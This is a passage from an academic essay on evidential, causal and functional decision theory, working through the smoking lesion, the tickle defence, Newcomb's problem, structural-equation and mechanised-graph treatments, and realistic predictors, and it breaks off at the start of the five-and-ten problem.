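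Conditioning on the act changes the probability of the lesion. Smokers with the lesion make up 40 percent of the population and smokers without it 10 percent, so 80 percent of smokers have the lesion, compared with 20 percent of abstainers. The risk of cancer is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 for a smoker and 0.18 for an abstainer, which gives an evidential value of 10 − 42 = −32 for smoking and −18 for abstaining.

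| Act | Causal value | Evidential value | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −20 | −32 | −12 |
| Abstain | −30 | −18 | +12 |

Smoking is worth 10 more than not smoking under CDT and 14 less under EDT. This change of 24 is the difference between the two selection terms. In size, each term is a 0.12 difference in cancer risk multiplied by the loss of 100 from cancer, and the lesion accounts for all of that difference in risk.

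Evidential value favors abstaining only if the correlation between smoking and the lesion is strong enough. The evidential advantage of smoking is 10 − 40g, where g is the probability of the lesion among smokers minus its probability among abstainers. Here g is 0.6, so the advantage is −14. If 62.5 percent of people with the lesion and 37.5 percent of people without it smoked, g would be 0.25 and both acts would have an evidential value of −25.

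### The tickle defence

An evidential decision theorist can accept this calculation for an agent who knows nothing about herself except that she belongs to the population. But the lesion works through an urge, and people can usually feel their urges. An agent who has noticed her urge has already learnt whatever she could have learnt about the lesion from her act. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, after an imagined sensation that accompanies the underlying condition. Ellery Eells gave its best-known version in the early 1980s.

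To put numbers on this, suppose 90 percent of people with the lesion feel the urge, against 10 percent of the rest. People who feel it smoke with a probability of 0.875 and the others with a probability of 0.125, and the lesion has no further influence on what they do. These figures reproduce the original smoking rates of 80 and 20 percent. They also imply

P(lesion | urge and smoke) = P(lesion | urge and abstain) = P(lesion | urge) = 0.9

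In the usual terminology, the urge screens off the act from the lesion.

| | Feels the urge | Doesn't feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the lesion | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Risk of cancer | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Evidential value of smoking | −36 | −4 |
| Evidential value of abstaining | −46 | −14 |

EDT now recommends smoking to everyone, by the same margin of 10 as CDT. The original evidential values are averages of the values in this table. Seven in eight smokers feel the urge, so the average for smoking is close to −36, while seven in eight abstainers don't, so the average for abstaining is close to −14. Feeling the urge is bad news, but the agent already has that news when she deliberates, and abstaining can't improve it.

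The defence requires accurate introspection. Suppose the agent has only an impression of whether she feels the urge, and the impression is sometimes wrong at random. The next table is for an agent who has the impression that she feels it.

| Probability that the impression is right | Smoke | Abstain | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −35.5 | −32.0 | Abstaining |
| 0.95 | −35.8 | −37.4 | Smoking |
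| 1 | −36.0 | −46.0 | Smoking |

When such impressions are 90 percent accurate, abstaining is still fairly good evidence that hers was mistaken and that she has no urge, so EDT recommends abstaining. It gives the same recommendations to an agent who has the impression that she has no urge.

The defence can also fail when introspection is perfect, if the lesion influences the choice by a second route that the agent can't feel. Her act would then be evidence about the lesion even after she had taken the urge into account. The usual story doesn't specify whether such a route exists. In the forum discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, one participant asks if the people in the story can simply check whether they enjoy smoking. The reply is that they can in some versions but not in others, and that there seems to be no consensus on the scenario. Fallenstein doubts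 that the case counts against EDT as a theory for AI systems, since such a system would know its own utility function and so whether it valued smoking.

### From tickles to metatickles

Eells wanted a defence that didn't depend on the agent happening to have the right sensation. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, he proposed that a rational agent always has a suitable tickle in her own beliefs and desires. If she chooses rationally, a common cause can influence her act only through those beliefs and desires. So once she knows them, the act gives her no further information about the cause. A proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires is called a metatickle.

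Paul Horwich objected that the agent might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. If she isn't sure that she maximises expected utility, she could still learn something from what she does. Lewis accepted the argument for fully rational agents but thought that decision theory should also advise people who don't know themselves well. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since its users need probabilities for every relevant causal hypothesis, and that we should compare each theory in its best version. I think this only partly answers Lewis. The agent with 90 percent accuracy is doing everything else right, and EDT still recommends that she give up 10 for no causal benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel added that even where the defence leads EDT to the correct recommendation, it does so for the wrong reason.

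Brian Skyrms raised a further difficulty about how the agent comes to know her final beliefs and desires. Huttegger sets it out for Newcomb's problem, but it also applies to smoking. Let p be the agent's probability that she will smoke. While she deliberates, p rises if smoking currently has the higher evidential value and falls if abstaining does. Skyrms also assumed that the correlation between act and state disappears as p approaches 0 or 1, because an agent who is nearly certain what she'll do has learnt nearly everything she can about her inclinations.

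For example, let g = 2.4p(1 − p), which is 0.6 when p is 0.5. An agent who starts at p = 0.5 finds abstaining better, so p falls. When p reaches about 0.12, g has dropped to 0.25 and the two acts have equal value. Deliberation stops there, while the agent is still undecided and her act is still evidence about the lesion. Only an agent who starts with p above about 0.88 becomes certain that she will smoke.

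Eells answered by giving the agent an urgency to decide, which pushes her away from indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of her preferences, so Eells has in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger instead lets reflection reduce g whatever the value of p. The agent may lean towards abstaining at first. But she keeps learning about her attitudes even when the two acts have equal value, so g falls below 0.25, smoking becomes the better act, and p rises to 1.

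The metatickle defence works if reflection eventually uncovers nearly everything that the act could reveal. Huttegger grants that it sometimes won't, but says it should if the agent has "integrity", meaning that she chooses purely on the basis of her probabilities, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. An agent lacks integrity if her lesion also influences her choice in some other way. She may know that she lacks it, and believing so isn't irrational. The defence therefore narrows the conflict between EDT and CDT without removing it.

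### One agent and the population

The risks of 0.42 and 0.18 are frequencies among other people. A 2013 forum post, *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory*, argues that an agent need not adopt them as her own probabilities. A random variable has one value in each possible world, so "the result of this roll" and "the result of the next roll" are different variables, even if the die is the same. In the same way, an arrow from smoking to cancer in a causal diagram is shorthand for a separate arrow for each person. Suppose we number the people in the data from 1 to n and the agent 0. EDT needs P(cancer₀ | smoke₀), but the data contain no observation of either variable. The agent must estimate this probability from what she knows, and the post allows her to use a causal model.

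The post continues a dispute with Ilya Shpitser, a specialist in causal inference. Shpitser had proposed an example about an HIV drug whose recipients die more often because they were already sicker. A doctor who conditions on the patient records would withhold a useful drug and, in Shpitser's version, go to jail. The post's author replied that the records give probabilities for other patients, which are different random variables from those for the patient being treated. Critics in the comments thought the author made the distinction between EDT and CDT meaningless by allowing EDT to use any method of estimation, including Pearl's do-operator.

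I think the post is right that data about other people bear on the agent only through an assumption that connects her with them. The simplest is that she is one more draw from the same population. If she accepts it, P(cancer₀ | smoke₀) is 0.42 in any notation. Using a causal model doesn't change this, because if the lesion causes smoking, smokers are more likely to have the lesion. The post claims that EDT turns into CDT if the agent estimates with a causal model. For that to happen, she would have to replace the conditional probability with P(cancer | do(smoke)), which is 0.3, and she would then no longer be conditioning.

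The estimate changes when the agent learns something that distinguishes her from the population, such as that she has the urge, or that she is about to decide by comparing expected utilities, which is not how most people in the data came to smoke. Using CDT also requires assuming that the population's overall cancer risk of 0.3 applies to her. In this problem the assumption doesn't affect CDT's recommendation, since smoking is better by 10 at any level of risk.

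One commenter imagines programming a robot whose goal is to avoid fires. Its model contains two variables, fire and alarm, and it can switch the alarm off. If it picks the act with the best conditional probability, it will silence the alarm to make a fire less likely. When someone objects that anyone can tell an alarm they have triggered from one they haven't, the commenter answers that people do this by intuition, which a program lacks, and that the designer must supply either a third variable for the button or a causal graph. A learning system faces the same confounding problem if it treats records of other agents' acts as a guide to its own.

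### Agents as settings of error terms

Sjölander makes the relation between an agent and a population part of the mathematics. He describes the case with structural equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and an error term. The error term covers everything else that affects the variable. He leaves the functions unspecified, but with the numbers above they could be:

G := 1 if ε_G < 0.5, otherwise 0

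A := 1 if ε_A < 0.2 + 0.6G, otherwise 0

Y := 1 if ε_Y < 0.1 + 0.4G, otherwise 0

U := 10A − 100Y

G stands for the lesion, A for smoking, Y for cancer and U for the payoff. The error terms are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The sign := means that causation runs from right to left.

In this framework, an agent is one setting of the error terms. Someone with ε_G = 0.3, ε_A = 0.7 and ε_Y = 0.4 has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer, for a payoff of −90. If we set A to 0 and keep her error terms the same, she still gets cancer, for a payoff of −100. The conditional expectation for smoking averages over the agents who do smoke, while the interventional expectation averages over all agents, with smoking imposed on each.

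Sjölander then adds two variables, D for the agent's decision theory and M for her subjective model of the equations. For an agent who follows EDT or CDT, D and M fully determine the act. So if the lesion affects neither D nor M, it can influence smoking only in people who follow some other theory or none. The correlation in the population data depends on such people.

Sjölander's personal decision theory, under which each agent maximises her own counterfactual utility, gives the same answer as CDT when smoking is harmless, because everyone gains 10 by smoking. But he also allows for smoking to cause cancer in some people. Suppose 5 percent of people would get cancer if they smoked but not otherwise. Each of them loses 90 by smoking, and everyone else gains 10. The average effect of smoking is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so under CDT, as he defines it, everyone should smoke. Under personal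 decision theory, those 5 percent abstain, and the average gain is 9.5.

To compare theories, Sjölander imagines a policymaker who can get the whole population to follow one of them, for instance through education. The score of a theory d is E[U(d)], the average utility if everyone followed it. With the original numbers, CDT scores −20 and EDT scores −30. EDT's score is lower than the expected −18 because once everyone abstains, half of the abstainers have the lesion.

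Two assumptions support his results. One is that agents have correct subjective models of whatever their theory asks them to maximise. The other is that the theory an agent follows affects her utility only through her act. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to the same act, and personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory at all. The proof of the second result is a single inequality:

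E[max_a U(a, ε)] ≥ E[U(A(d), ε)]

The left side gives each agent the act that is best for her, and the right side gives her whatever act theory d selects.

The first assumption matters most. EDT and CDT require agents to know only population averages, but a follower of personal decision theory must know exactly what each act would yield for her, including whether she will get cancer. Her advantage may come more from this knowledge than from her decision rule. Lewis's version of CDT uses the agent's own probabilities, and it would recommend the same act if these reflected the same knowledge. Sjölander suspects that some authors had this reading of CDT in mind, though he found no clear statement of it. He also notes that, given consistency, the evidential and causal values are equal for a single agent whose error terms are known. The tickle defence relies on a weaker form of the same idea,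 since the agent needs to know only enough about herself to make her act uninformative.

Sjölander says the assumption of correct models has a "touch of circularity" for EDT, because the conditional expectation that selects the act depends on how people act. He answers that the model exists first and causes the acts, and reality may then turn out to match it. With the numbers used here, it would not match in a population of only EDT agents. The value of abstaining would be −18 in their model, but the true average among abstainers would be −30.

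The second assumption would fail if following CDT made people so introspective that their well-being suffered. It also fails when a predictor responds to the agent's decision theory, as can happen in Newcomb's problem.

### When the best act is to do nothing

The tickle defence deals with a confounder by conditioning on more information. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT also goes wrong where there is no confounder. In the paper's example, your computer usually works but sometimes freezes, you know nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave the computer alone, because that won't affect the probability that it works, while tinkering will lower it.

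In evidential terms, the first claim becomes P(works | leave) = P(works), and the second becomes P(works | tinker) < P(works). But the unconditional probability is a weighted average:

P(works) = P(leave) · P(works | leave) + P(tinker) · P(works | tinker)

The average of two terms can't equal one of them if the other is lower. Vassend concludes that under EDT an act the agent considers irrelevant to the desired outcome can never be the single best act. He assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to the agent's own acts would fit her other beliefs, not that she actually has such probabilities.

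The proof has a gap, because both claims can be true together if P(tinker) is zero. Vassend multiplies a strict inequality by the probability of each act and treats the result as still strict, but it stays strict only if some act other than leaving the computer alone has a positive probability. He asks only for some consistent assignment of probabilities, and certainty that you will leave the computer alone is one. His conclusion therefore holds only for agents who are not certain that they will leave the computer alone.

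Even for those agents, EDT can recommend the right act. Vassend describes a system that works when its two parts are in the same position. Suppose the first part is equally likely to be in either of two positions and the second matches it 90 percent of the time. Forcing the second part into a fixed position breaks the link between them and lowers the probability of a match to 0.5. The probability that the system works is therefore 0.9 conditional on leaving it alone and 0.5 conditional on interfering, so EDT recommends leaving it alone. If you think there is a 0.8 probability that you will leave it alone, your overall probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving it alone does look like good news under EDT, since 0.9 is higher than 0.82.

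Vassend thinks this reply has a drawback. If a computer has frozen about once every three weeks, it seems natural to give it an unconditional probability of 2/3 of getting through the next week without freezing. An evidential agent can't do so without considering how likely she is to meddle with it. This drawback seems small to me, because the record comes from weeks in which nobody meddled, so she can use 2/3 as the probability conditional on leaving the computer alone.

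Several reviewers and commentators told Vassend that EDT takes no position on where conditional probabilities come from. He answers, much as the critics in the forum did, that an evidential agent could then copy the interventional probabilities. In the smoking case, the agent could set P(cancer | smoke) to 0.3 and would not need a tickle. This is a good objection to letting agents choose any conditional probabilities they like, but the computer's owner isn't doing that. She believes that an undisturbed computer will behave as it did before, which evidential reasoners are entitled to believe.

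The averaging argument also applies to CDT if the causal graph includes the agent's act as a variable. Without a confounder, P(works) is the average of P(works | do(leave)) and P(works | do(tinker)), weighted by the probabilities of the acts. Vassend avoids this by keeping the acts outside the graph, so that P(works) describes the computer before anyone decides whether to touch it. Savage also gave acts no probability. The argument is a reason to leave the agent's own act out of the distribution, and it counts equally against versions of CDT that include the act.

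## When the act has been predicted: Newcomb's problem

Unlike the smoking problem, Newcomb's problem includes a predictor who reacts to how the agent makes decisions. The agent stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday the predictor studied her. If he expected her to one-box, he put the million in the opaque box, and if he expected her to two-box, he left it empty. She knows these rules and knows that he is usually right.

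William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick later read the letters that *Scientific American* readers sent about it and reported on them in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, and the other 17 thought the set-up impossible or contradictory.

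### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right with probability R about people who take one box, and with the same probability about people who take both. With payoffs in dollars, the evidential values are

E[X | A = one] = R × 1,000,000

E[X | A = both] = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher evidential value when (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, that is, when the predictor's reliability R is above 0.5005. At R = 0.9, the evidential value is 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. If the sure payment is K and the prize is M, the threshold is 1/2 + K/(2M). Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the threshold rises only to 0.55 when the prize is ten times the sure payment.

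So EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, but the statistician Neal thinks many people would still take one. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner had worked out the 0.5005 threshold themselves and saw no further problem.

EDT favours taking one box when the predictor's success rates among one-boxers and two-boxers, R₁ and R₂, add up to more than 1.001. A high overall success rate does not guarantee this. If 99 percent of people take both boxes, someone who predicts two-boxing for everybody is right 99 percent of the time, but he always leaves the opaque box empty, so EDT recommends taking both.

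Under CDT, the agent evaluates both acts using the same value of p, her probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever p and R are. In the table, R = 0.9 and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, so p = 0.5.

| Act | Causal value | Evidential value | Selection term |
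|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 500,000 | 900,000 | +400,000 |
| Take both boxes | 501,000 | 101,000 | −400,000 |

William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, objected to the selection term, though he didn't call it that. He complained that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what each choice would pay the same person. Nozick replied that the difficulty is how to calculate the probabilities for that one person.

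### Two tables for one story

To put the problem in Savage's form, we have to choose the states. The contents of the opaque box are one natural choice.

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by 1,000 in each column, so it dominates. But we could instead use the predictor's success or failure.

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
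|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates. If "predictor right" has a probability of 0.9, Savage's formula gives 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. One-boxing has the higher value whenever that probability is above 0.5005.

The tables contain the same four possibilities and the same four payoffs, but differ on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. If a two-boxer goes home with $1,000, her opaque box was empty and the predictor was right about her. In the first table, the other entry in her column is 0, so she would have got nothing by taking one box. In the second table, it is 1,000,000. Both tables satisfy consistency, since each gives every agent the payoff she actually received. We can't use records of choices and winnings to decide between the tables, because they don't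 show what people would have won by choosing differently.

Savage's theory doesn't determine which table to use either. The states in the first table, "box full" and "box empty", are causally independent of the act but not probabilistically independent of it, since "box full" has a probability of 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. In the second table, the states are probabilistically independent of the act, since "predictor right" has a probability of 0.9 either way. But she can affect whether he is right: if the box is full, taking it alone makes him right and taking both makes him wrong. Savage's form includes neither causal relations nor probabilities for acts, so it can't express either kind of independence.

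With suitable weights, each side can also use the other's table. Jeffrey's conditional probabilities give one-boxing a value of 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000 in both tables. A causal decision theorist who uses the second table has to give "predictor right" a probability of p under one-boxing and 1 − p under two-boxing, which again makes two-boxing better by 1,000.

### The case for taking both boxes

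Nozick had once considered using dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise maximising expected utility with conditional probabilities. This rule would favour one-boxing, but he rejected it because of an example with the same structure as the smoking lesion. In his example, a gene for a fatal disease also inclines people towards scholarship. A man who may have the gene somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but under the rule he should play baseball, which Nozick called "perfectly wild" reasoning.

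He warned, though, that a clear case doesn't settle a difficult one just by resembling it, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who relies on the parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem is less clear without giving a reason to decide the two cases differently.

A version Nozick mentions makes the causal argument more vivid. Suppose the far side of the opaque box is transparent, and someone has been looking into it for a week. Whether that person sees $1 million or nothing, he knows that the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

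Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, state the principle behind this argument. One option causally dominates another if it does better in every state and the agent knows she has no influence over which state obtains. The contents of the box meet this condition, but the state of the driver's windscreen in the extortion example does not. Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they then argue that it can be rational to choose a causally dominated option.

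Spencer and Wells start with a problem in which CDT seems to give bad advice. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in box B if he expected her to take A, $100 in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so their causal values add up to $100, and at least one box has a causal value of $50 or more, which exceeds the envelope's $40. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, although whichever box she takes will probably be empty. They say that she should take the envelope, and they turn such cases into counterexamples to causal dominance.

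Their new argument for two-boxing depends on an option's actual value, the value of the outcome it would in fact produce. In Newcomb's problem the agent knows which option has the higher actual value and can act on that knowledge, whereas in the envelope problem she knows that one of the boxes would pay more than $40 but not which one.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers reply that they end up with more money. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000, and everyone can work this out beforehand.

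In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, the million was almost never there, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had made the same point, that irrational people will do well if someone good at predicting behaviour rewards predicted irrationality.

Lewis asked whether one-boxers could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make rational people poor, and reluctantly concluded that they can't. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million only for people he expects to make the irrational choice by evidential standards. If one-boxing were irrational, taking one box would be excellent evidence of a million, which would make it rational. The same reasoning applies if two-boxing were irrational. If the two were tied, neither would be irrational, so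 the predictor would leave nothing, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000. Every case leads to a contradiction, so by evidential standards nobody can knowingly make an irrational choice and expect to get rich from it. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, since each side can consistently keep its own view of what the money proves.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells treats the wealth argument as an inference to the best explanation, from the fact that one-boxers are richer to the conclusion that they choose better. He imagines an observer who puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both, the one-boxers will be richer, but only because they were given better opportunities, and they would have been richer still if they had taken both boxes. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem.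 If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have the neural property that the predictor rewards.

EDT also recommends two-boxing in the eye-colour case, as Wells notes, because the agent already knows her eye colour, but she has no such knowledge in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, concede that a predictor could reward people for a way of thinking, such as always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet, and that this would prove nothing about how to choose. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act he expects, however the agent arrives at it, so she can get the million just by predictably taking one box.

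This is the best available reply to one-boxers, although the word "predictably" makes it less conclusive than it looks. By the time the agent chooses, she can no longer cause the predictor to expect something else. Ahmed (2019) questions the appeal to opportunities in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts for his own reasons, but a hidden device would have made him do the same thing if he had been about to do otherwise. Philosophers often say that the device takes away his opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to win more.

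Wells also designed a problem meant to turn the wealth argument against EDT while giving everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor forecasts which she will do and then sets a light. The light is on if there is a cheque and he expects her to take the box for free, and off if there is a bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses another coin to set it. She can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to decide without seeing it.

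Assume that the predictor never errs. If the light is on, paying for the box proves that it contains a cheque, for a gain of $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-third chance of a bill, for an expected gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free proves that it contains a bill, for a loss of $4,000, while paying has an expected loss of about $3,667. An EDT agent would therefore pay for the box in either case if she looked, and lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays the $2,000 fee instead of looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

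Evidential decision theorists dispute this result. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* argues that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his main claim is true. His example can be developed into four different problems, and in each one EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's.

### Choosing the output of a decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent values an act by what follows if her decision function outputs it, whereas EDT and CDT use what follows if she performs it. Her decision function is the fixed procedure that takes her beliefs and goals and selects an act. FDT therefore replaces X_a, the payoff from act a, with the payoff if the function outputs a, where that output is changed everywhere it makes a difference.

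Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who reason in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent following CDT holds her twin's choice fixed, calculates that she gains $1,000 by defecting, and defects. An agent following FDT compares the $1,000,000 she gets if their shared reasoning leads to cooperation with the $1,000 she gets if it leads to defection, and cooperates.

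Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, though he doesn't have to be the agent's twin. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the two results "subjunctively depend" on the same function. The act and the prediction likewise depend on the agent's decision function, so changing its output changes both. At 99 percent accuracy, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000.

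These are EDT's numbers, but FDT justifies them differently. Under FDT, "predictor right" and "predictor wrong" are suitable states, provided that the predictor's errors don't depend on the output. "Box full" and "box empty" are unsuitable because the contents change with the output. In the smoking problem, the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so FDT holds her risk of cancer fixed and recommends smoking. If we set aside the tickle defence, neither EDT nor CDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, as FDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares support treating the two problems differently by pointing out that even a CDT agent would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor made his prediction, but would never bind herself not to smoke.

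The main difficulty is that a fixed function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's function outputs "one box", it does so by logical necessity, so asking what would happen if it output "both boxes" is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Ordinary causal reasoning gives no answer, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. A theory of such suppositions would have to specify which other mathematical facts change with the output and which stay the same. For example, it would have to cover a predictor whose function differs slightly from the agent's but usually gives the same results.

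Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They also consider letting the agent imagine using a different function, which is at least logically possible. But the predictor modelled her actual function, so she would also have to imagine his model of that function giving the new result, and the problem returns. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians already reason about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictory. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician who doesn't know whether a claim is true can give it a probability, but an FDT agent must also evaluate outputs after working out that her function doesn't produce them.

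### Adding a node for each rule

Causal graphs can show more precisely where these theories differ, but the graphs used so far don't represent how the agent chooses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives every variable an extra parent, called its mechanism, which sets the probabilities of the variable's values given its other causes. An act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule.

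In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's rule has arrows to her act and to the predictor's rule, which has an arrow to the prediction. The act and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow connects the act and the prediction, because they are correlated only through the agent's rule.

An EDT agent conditions on the act, which gives her information about her rule, and through it about the predictor's rule, the prediction and the payoff. A CDT agent intervenes on the act. This cuts the arrow from her rule to the act, so the supposed act gives her no information about the prediction. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction.

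MacDermott and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of graph. In a physical graph, changing one agent's rule does not change her twin's rule, even if both have the same source code. In a logical graph, the change affects every copy. Combining this distinction with the choice between acts and rules gives six theories.

| Theory | Operation | Graph | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
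| EDT | Condition on the act | Either | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the act | Physical | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervene on the act | Logical | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | Either | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule | Physical | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule | Logical | One box | Cooperate |

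Updateless theories evaluate a rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed, which matters if she can look inside the box before choosing. For updateful FDT, MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow between rule and act, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule.

The row for updateless CDT shows that one-boxing doesn't require logical causation. The predictor examined the agent's rule before filling the box, so changing that rule physically changes the prediction. Cooperating with the twin does require logical causation, because neither agent's physical rule causes the other's. A defender of CDT can still object that an agent in front of the boxes can no longer change the rule that the predictor examined yesterday. The graph shows the effects of changing the rule, but not whether the agent can change it.

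The theories also need different data. An EDT agent can use observations of what similar people did and won. A CDT agent can use a randomised trial, provided that the predictor can't foresee who will be assigned to which act. If he fills half of the boxes, people assigned to take one box will average $500,000 and those assigned to take both will average $501,000. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues know of no procedure, even in principle, for finding the effects of changing every instance of a function at once. They call this an "epistemic problem" and think that updateless EDT, which needs only observed correlations, is probably an adequate substitute.

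### Predictors that could exist

In August 2026, Neal worked out how a real predictor could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to conflict, in answer to some philosophers who dismiss the problem as science fiction. His predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then bases its predictions on the proportion of one-boxers in each category.

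In one example, 80 percent of people belong to a category in which 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to a category in which 55 percent do. A predictor who forecasts the more common choice in each category is correct for 73.3 percent of one-boxers and 89.4 percent of two-boxers. He can equalize the two rates by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9 percent of the first. He is then correct for 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers. At that accuracy, the evidential value of one-boxing is 770,000 and that of two-boxing is 231,000.

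To learn the proportions, he would first have to run fake trials on people who believed the trials were real, because answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable. Neal thinks this would pose only ordinary difficulties for someone with enough money and few scruples.

An experiment that Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published in 1992 came close to this. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65 percent took one box. The program didn't exist, but the psychologists later found that a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the psychologists chose and tested the rule on data from the same 40 people.

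The conflict between EDT and CDT disappears if participants know too much. Someone who knows that she is in the first category, and knows how the predictor treats it, assigns a probability of 0.139 to the box being full whatever she does. As in the tickle defence, what she already knows screens off her act, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. A genuine Newcomb problem therefore needs a participant who knows how accurate the predictor is, but not enough about his method to work out what he predicted for her.

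Neal argues that in such cases she should take both boxes. Taking only one would be a sign that she belongs to a group whose members tend to find a million, but it wouldn't put her in that group. This makes the causal argument more concrete, but an evidential decision theorist can accept every detail and still prefer the act with the higher average return.

Neal reaches the opposite conclusion, that CDT recommends taking one box, for a predictor who is almost never wrong. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. On a functionalist view of the mind, which identifies mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, the simulation would be conscious and have the same experiences as the participant. Someone deciding how many boxes to take therefore couldn't tell whether she was the participant or the simulation. If she is the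 simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, and CDT takes that effect into account.

FDT may recommend the same choices as Neal for both kinds of predictor. A simulation computes the participant's decision function, but a tally of people by height and birthplace does not, so the tally probably does not subjunctively depend on her function's output. If it doesn't, an FDT agent would take both boxes when the predictor uses the tally and one box when he uses a simulation.

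CDT's recommendation in the simulation case also depends on what the agent values. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is real or simulated, and she cares about the real participant's winnings in either case. Choosing one box then has a 0.5 chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000, if she is simulated, and a 0.5 chance of giving up $1,000, if she is real, so its expected advantage over taking both boxes is $499,500. If she cares only about money she will live to spend, and the predictor switches the simulation off once it has chosen, the $1,000,000 gain no longer counts for her and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

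## When the agent knows what it will do: the five-and-ten problem

Under FDT, an agent has to evaluate outputs that its decision function could not have produced. A similar difficulty arises without any predictor when an agent knows its own choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. It should obviously take the ten. But suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will, so that P(A = 5) = 0. The evidential value of taking the five is

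E[X | A = 5] = Σ_x x · P(X = x and A = 5) / P(A = 5)

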